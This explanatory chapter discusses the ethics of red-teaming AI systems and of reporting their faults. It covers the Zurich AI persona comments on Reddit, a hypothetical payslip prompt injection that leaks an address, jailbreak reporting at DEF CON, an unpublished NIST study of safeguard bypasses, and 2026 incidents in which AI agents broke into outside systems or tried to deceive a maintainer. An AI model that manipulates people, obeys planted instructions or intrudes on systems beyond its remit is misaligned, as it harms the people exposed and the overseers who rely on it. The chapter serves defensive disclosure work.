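The researchers' best argument was the need for surprise, but that only required that the individual reviewers not know about the test. Companies regularly send their own staff fake scam emails with management's permission. The researchers could have approached one or two of the project's leaders, agreed on how to stop a bad patch, and dropped the idea if the leaders refused.

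### AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. For some comments, another AI system guessed the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

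The researchers defended the experiment by saying that criminals or governments could secretly run similar campaigns, so society needed to know how well they worked. They said that telling users would have spoiled the experiment, and that a researcher had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, but it had also advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. Its advice wasn't binding.

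The forum's moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. Somebody who describes her own assault to a person she believes is a fellow survivor hasn't agreed to confide in a machine. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same forum to study persuasion without posting its models' replies there. After the outcry, the researchers agreed not to publish their draft, in which they claimed that the AI had been several times as persuasive as human commenters. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

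### When deception or contact with outsiders is permissible

The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information from subjects only if this is truly necessary, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if there is a plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. The Linux and Reddit cases suggest adding outside permission, because in both of them the researchers decided for themselves that the community could bear the cost. A red team that wants to deceive or contact outsiders should be able to answer yes to four questions:

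1. Would every honest method fail to answer the question?
2. Is the worst likely harm to any outsider no greater than the ordinary annoyances of their day?
3. Has somebody entitled to speak for those people agreed, and can an independent reviewer stop the test?
4. Will the team tell people afterwards, and delete their data if they ask?

The Linux experiment fails the third question, and the Reddit one fails at least the first three.

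Suppose the council wants to know whether its helpline staff would correct a false deadline the assistant had given. A tester could phone them, pretend to be a claimant and repeat the mistake. Warning the staff would spoil the test, and a five-minute call would do them little harm. The test would be acceptable if Helen Marsh and the staff union agreed, the testers avoided busy hours, nobody scored individual workers, and the council told everyone afterwards. The rules of engagement forbid tricking staff, so the signatories would have to change them first.

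By contrast, the council must not secretly give half of its real claimants a less accurate assistant to see who notices, because one of them could miss a deadline and lose her home. It could pay volunteers to act out invented claims instead.

The third question is too strict for some tests of powerful institutions. Researchers have long sent employers matched applications from invented people to detect racial discrimination, and an employer that discriminates is unlikely to agree to the test. In such cases an independent ethics board should decide in the employer's place. The exception suits a study of how an organisation treats the public. It wouldn't cover the Reddit users, who were private individuals talking about their own lives.

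An AI agent can't answer these questions for itself during a run. In AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer. Nobody had asked the maintainer's permission, because nobody had planned the contact. The containment should block every message to an outsider unless the reviewer has approved a plan that names the people the agent may contact.

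## Reporting findings and telling those who were harmed

Suppose one of the council's testers hides an instruction in a payslip, and the assistant responds with the address of a claimant's former partner. The claimant and the address are made up, but the fault is in the developer's software, which the thirty other councils use with real claimants.

The council now has to save the evidence, reproduce the fault, rate how serious it is, tell whoever can fix it, warn the other councils, test the repair and decide what to publish. Some of these jobs will overlap. For example, if real addresses may be leaking elsewhere, the council has to send a warning before it has a polished report.

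### Saving and reproducing the fault

The tester should save the payslip, the whole conversation, the time, the account, and the versions of the model, instructions and filters. According to the National Law Review's summary of US practices of October 2026, organisations should also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the logs after an incident involving an AI agent, as far as an investigation needs them. The logs should include actions that the agent tried but the controls rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Lawyers should settle beforehand how keeping these records fits with privacy rules that require the organisation to delete data.

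The tester then uploads the same payslip repeatedly to find out how often the attack works. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed how an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes it hard for investigators to recreate an incident. If the assistant gives the address in 6 of 20 attempts, the tester's report should include the 14 failures too. Otherwise, the developer might try the attack once, see it fail and close the case.

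### The standard of proof at DEF CON 2024

The main dispute at a later DEF CON exercise, in August 2024, was how much evidence a finding needs. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that, over two days, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and answers. The participants submitted 200 flaw reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

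A report had to show that the behaviour mattered, that the evidence supported the claim, and that the behaviour contradicted the model's published documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the hacker had shown only one example of a known kind of failure, which could have been a rare accident rather than a systematic fault. The software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the successes.

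This frustrated people from computer security, where one working break-in is enough proof. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic fault. Hackers could then mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so the panel stopped paying for single prompts by the end of the day. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the later change. He kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate systematic faults, and earned $2,350.

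Another participant found that the documentation could be read as endorsing OLMo for legal advice, which the model gave readily and sometimes wrongly. The panel changed the documentation to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues say this makes such harm much less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure the effect, and the model could still give legal advice to anyone who hadn't read the documentation.

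Some of the people who wrote the paper also ran the panel, so they were partly assessing their own work. Still, the exercise is decent evidence that outsiders can learn to write useful reports in two days if somebody helps them. The council shouldn't hold the public to the $500 standard. A claimant who says the assistant gave her the wrong deadline has done enough, and council staff can ask the assistant the same question another 20 times.

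### Rating the severity

A violent former partner needs the address only once and can keep trying, so a success rate of 6 in 20 is more serious than it may sound. At 30% per attempt, his chance of getting it within ten attempts is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10). The rating for a deliberate attack should therefore reflect what a persistent person could achieve. The rate per question is the better guide for wrong advice to honest users, who will probably ask once.

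The rating also depends on whose harm the rater considers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agency that runs the portal rated the incident "low" in impact because it had no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, agrees that the data was "non-sensitive" but calls the event "obviously unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because the harm to any patient was slight but a foreign company's software had broken into a government system. A single rating can't express both, so the council should separately record the likely harm to one person, the number of people at risk and any wider damage to public trust.

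### Telling whoever can fix it

Computer security has a long-standing procedure called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a fault privately tells the organisation that can repair it, and the two agree on a date for going public. The finder withholds the technical details until the repair is ready or the date passes. Security teams often allow about 90 days. The deadline matters because a company that can keep a fault secret indefinitely has less reason to fix it.

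AI makes reporting faults harder because one fault can affect many organisations. Hundreds of deployers may build on the same model. An attack on one developer's model may also work on its competitors' models, so telling only that developer would leave the others exposed. The repair may not reach everyone at once. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it for every customer, but a deployer that has downloaded an open model has to replace its own copy.

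The reporting channels are poorly suited to this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight systems coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but didn't ask separately for its version or how the reporter had accessed it, which developers need to know. Only two asked whether the reporter had gone public or was about to. *FLARE-AI* also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

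They build on a 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, which found that flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. Following that paper, they accept a wide range of flaws, including security holes, safety problems and other undesirable effects. Bad legal advice from a chatbot therefore qualifies even if nobody attacked the chatbot.

Their proposal, FLARE-AI, is a free online form that produces one report for many recipients. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Three opening questions establish whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Otherwise, the reporter can download the report or send it to chosen developers, security agencies and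 public databases.

The form would save the council's tester a lot of typing. The researchers have tried early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured reporting rates or repair times, so we don't know whether it gets flaws fixed sooner. They acknowledge that a system carrying details of unrepaired flaws could attract attackers, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally.

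### Warning the other councils

The thirty other councils need to know that uploaded documents can expose other people's records and that switching off uploads removes the risk, but not how the attack works. A warning limited to those facts gives an attacker a hint about where to look, but no working method. It is usually worth that risk when deployers can protect themselves at once.

The council should send the developer the full evidence on the day it confirms the fault, and ask it to warn every affected customer within, say, two working days. If the developer hasn't done so by then, the council should send the short warning itself. It can also ask for help from a coordination body such as the CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaws that affect several organisations. The contract should give the contractor the same right.

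Outsiders who report faults need an answer too. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies to publish a policy covering permitted testing, reporting channels and timelines for disclosure. It warns against automatic legal threats, which deter people trying to help. The council would do better to name a contact and promise a reply within a week than to rely on an unmonitored form.

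If the fault has already exposed a real person, somebody also has to tell that person. UK law requires an organisation to do so without undue delay when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. If the assistant revealed a woman's new address to her former partner, a letter to the home they used to share would reach him instead of her. The council should therefore phone her, say exactly what leaked and when, and offer help with her safety.

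Once the developer has a repair, the testers upload the payslip again. If the attack fails 20 times in a row, that is strong evidence that the repair has helped, because an attack that still worked 30% of the time would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. But an attack that still worked 10% of the time would have about a 12% chance of failing all 20 times (0.9^20). The testers need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The nine extra uploads are worth the time because the fault could reveal where someone is hiding.

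### Who gets to see the results

The developer has good reasons for secrecy, since details could help attackers and competitors. It also has bad reasons, such as embarrassment. But deployers can't protect their users from a fault they haven't heard of. Claimants may not care how the attack works, but they would want to know that uploading a payslip could expose somebody's address. McGregor and colleagues say that what to disclose and when remains an open question.

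Lawyers can make the conflict worse. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from opponents in court if those communications were for legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that a company might want this protection for its red-team results because an opponent could use them to show that the company knew about a flaw and did too little.

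Eichen and colleagues suggest two separate exercises. One team tests the product for ordinary business reasons, while outside lawyers direct another that looks for legal risks, such as copying or discrimination. The suggestion follows a lawsuit over a data breach at the retailer Target, which had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court protected the second. Eichen and colleagues thought privilege would probably cover a well-separated legal exercise in AI red-teaming, but they offered no guarantee because no court had directly ruled on the question when they wrote.

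Sharing even a summary can forfeit legal privilege, sometimes for related documents as well. Lawyers' safest advice is therefore to give regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible. That is sensible for a company expecting a lawsuit, but it could leave the thirty councils with a fault they don't know about. Defenders of privilege argue that without it, some companies would write less down or avoid testing for the worst problems, though nobody has measured how often either happens.

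Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, however. An opponent can still question employees about what the system does, even if they learned it from a privileged report. So the council could keep the lawyers' opinion on whether it could be liable confidential, and state in the ordinary test record that a hidden instruction exposed a record in 6 of 20 attempts. It should write the test record separately from the legal work from the start, because relabelling documents later could lead to a dispute. English privilege rules differ, and the council also has to answer freedom of information requests, so it needs its own legal advice.

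### The NIST report that nobody published

Governments also withhold findings. NIST never published the report on the October 2024 exercise at CAMLIS, in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking products from four companies. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 WIRED investigation, reports that the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. When testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati, for example, they could get Meta's Llama model to explain how to join terrorist groups.

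Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected resistance to diversity-related topics. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of administration wasn't the only obstacle. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

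The explanations for why the report went unpublished therefore rest on unnamed sources and guesswork. The evidence that it went unpublished is firmer. A participant writes in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report they wrote "was never published", and dates this to January 2025.

Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four owners may have learned about their models' faults. A firm that had built a Gujarati chatbot on Llama had no such chance. Publishing the exact prompts might have helped a terrorist recruiter, but a list of the weak languages would have helped deployers far more than attackers. Some findings carried almost no danger, such as the testers' report that parts of NIST's list of risks were too vague to use. NIST could have published that separately.

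### How quickly outsiders heard in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested how quickly AI companies tell people whose systems their agents have entered. Each case has two delays, the time before the company notices and the time from then until it tells anyone. A company that counts only the second delay can seem quick even if it went months without checking.

Anthropic began reviewing its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It identified all three of its incidents on Friday 24 July and sent notices the following Monday. It reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third when it went public on 30 July. Three days over a weekend is fast, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so the people affected by them heard between 88 and 117 days later.

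OpenAI was slower to act on what it knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed a public tip-off inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until 19 September.

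| Event | Test or training? | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest incidents, April | Hacking tests | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June | Accounts differ | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI agent in a New South Wales government system, around the end of September | Unclear | Not given separately | Within 48 hours, by OpenAI's account |

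TechRadar gives the total delay in the Medicare case as 84 days, which runs from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. Using Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days. Either way, it was shorter than the total delay for Anthropic's earliest incidents, although Anthropic's conduct after discovery was clearly better.

All of Anthropic's incidents arose in tests, but it is less certain that the Medicare breach did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, but also that the company found it while reviewing training incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes new precautions in OpenAI's "training environments". The agent's task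 was to research medical spending, so this wasn't a hacking test like Anthropic's. The case is better evidence of how a company treats outsiders than of how red teams treat them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more facts before it spoke to anyone, but he now thinks it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also accepted that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

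Checking first has some value, since a false alarm wastes a victim's time and too many teach people to ignore later warnings. But a first message can state what is uncertain. OpenAI's email did this reasonably well by listing what the model had read, what the company had found no evidence of, and what help it could offer. A shorter version in August, with a phone call to confirm that somebody had read it, would have let the agency close the security hole about a month sooner.

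Delay can also destroy evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If Services Australia had done so, it would have deleted the relevant logs two days after confirming the weakness. With the same limit, an organisation that Anthropic's model entered before 28 April would already have lost its records of the event by the time Anthropic wrote.

Public disclosure has sometimes been slower still. OpenAI discussed the "wiki incident" only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced its own rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within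 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party. The public could therefore wait longest to hear about incidents that affected outsiders. OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard and hopes its framework will be a first step towards one, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The reporting stage of the US practices

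The three US agencies offered a more general standard in October, and three of its ten practices cover reporting. According to the National Law Review, an organisation should first notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including systems the agent only passed through to reach its final target. It should give their security staff timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the developers and suppliers involved. It should also meet its legal duties to report, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about incidents and near misses, including why the agent acted as it did.

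The last practice is sharing details with the public. The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should do this "as early as feasible", where appropriate. A reluctant company could use those two qualifications to delay disclosure or avoid it.

In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and neglected the victims. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He advises potential victims to keep logs longer, make themselves easy for AI companies to find, and cancel any access an agent obtained, since a laboratory can revoke only credentials it controls.

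The charge is partly unfair, because the first duty in the reporting stage is to tell the victims. But the practices give a small company little help with what to do after the email arrives. His suggestion of putting notification terms in contracts with AI suppliers would help the council, which has such a contract, but not an organisation that somebody else's agent happened to target. In those cases, only a legal duty on the developer would give the victim a firm claim to be told quickly. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

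### When the test itself turns out to be faulty

Clients may also not hear about problems that a contractor discovers after their tests. Suppose the contractor ran a test for the council in March that seemed to go well. In June, while working for another client, it discovers that the test environment it used in March had an open internet connection. An ordinary contract may not require it to tell the council.

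A commentary in SC Media proposes three clauses to close this gap. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the test software version, network settings, targets, model and safeguards. If a component later proved materially faulty, the evaluator would have to notify every client whose runs passed through it, no matter whose test revealed the fault. Clients could also ask the evaluator to check old runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

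The warning matters even if no agent escaped, because a faulty set-up can also spoil the findings. While judging reports at DEF CON, the panel discovered that the WildGuard filter was connected to OLMo more permissively than expected. When the filter caught a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Some of the successful jailbreaks therefore reflected that connection as much as the model.

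The commentary limits the duty to warn to serious faults in components the client used, and it doesn't require the evaluator to name anyone else. That seems a fair answer to an evaluator who objects that constant warnings about trivial bugs would alarm its clients and expose other clients' business. The proposal is one writer's opinion, without evidence that such clauses work, though participants in NIST's workshop also wanted stronger contract terms on notification. The record of each run is the most urgent part of the proposal, because nobody can reconstruct it once the logs are gone.

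### A report in three layers

The council can resolve much of the conflict over secrecy by writing three documents about the same findings. They go to different readers at different times:

| Document | Readers | When | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer notice | The other councils that use the software | Within two working days of confirming the fault | The risk, the affected versions and what to do now |
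| Restricted annex | The developer's security staff, the council's test leader and an independent reviewer | The same day the council confirms the fault | The payslip, the full conversations and the steps to repeat the attack |
| Public summary | Claimants and everyone else | When the repair passes its retest, or on the agreed deadline | What the council tested, what it found, what it changed and what it didn't test |

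The notice should be short enough for a busy manager to act on before lunch:

> Text hidden in an uploaded document can make the benefits assistant reveal another person's record. This worked in 6 of 20 attempts on a test copy that contained only invented records. We don't know whether anyone has used it against real people. Please switch off uploads today and keep your logs from the past year. The developer has the full evidence. Farida Begum, our head of IT security, will phone you by Friday with an update, even if there is no fix yet.

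The public summary needs a different kind of honesty. It should give the number of attempts as well as the number of failures, and describe the instructions that testers received. It should also mention anything the testers had to leave out, such as the real document reader if the document firm refused permission:

> Testers spent 160 hours attacking the assistant and 40 hours checking repairs. They found that a document with hidden instructions could expose another person's record. The developer then changed its software, and the same attack failed in all 29 attempts. Other attacks of this kind may still work. We did not test the assistant in Polish or Urdu. If it gives you an answer that seems wrong, you can phone us and we will check it.

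If the deadline passes without a repair, the council should publish the summary anyway, keep uploads switched off and leave the method in the annex. Before publication, the independent reviewer should compare the summary with the annex and judge whether the annex would surprise a claimant who had seen only the summary.
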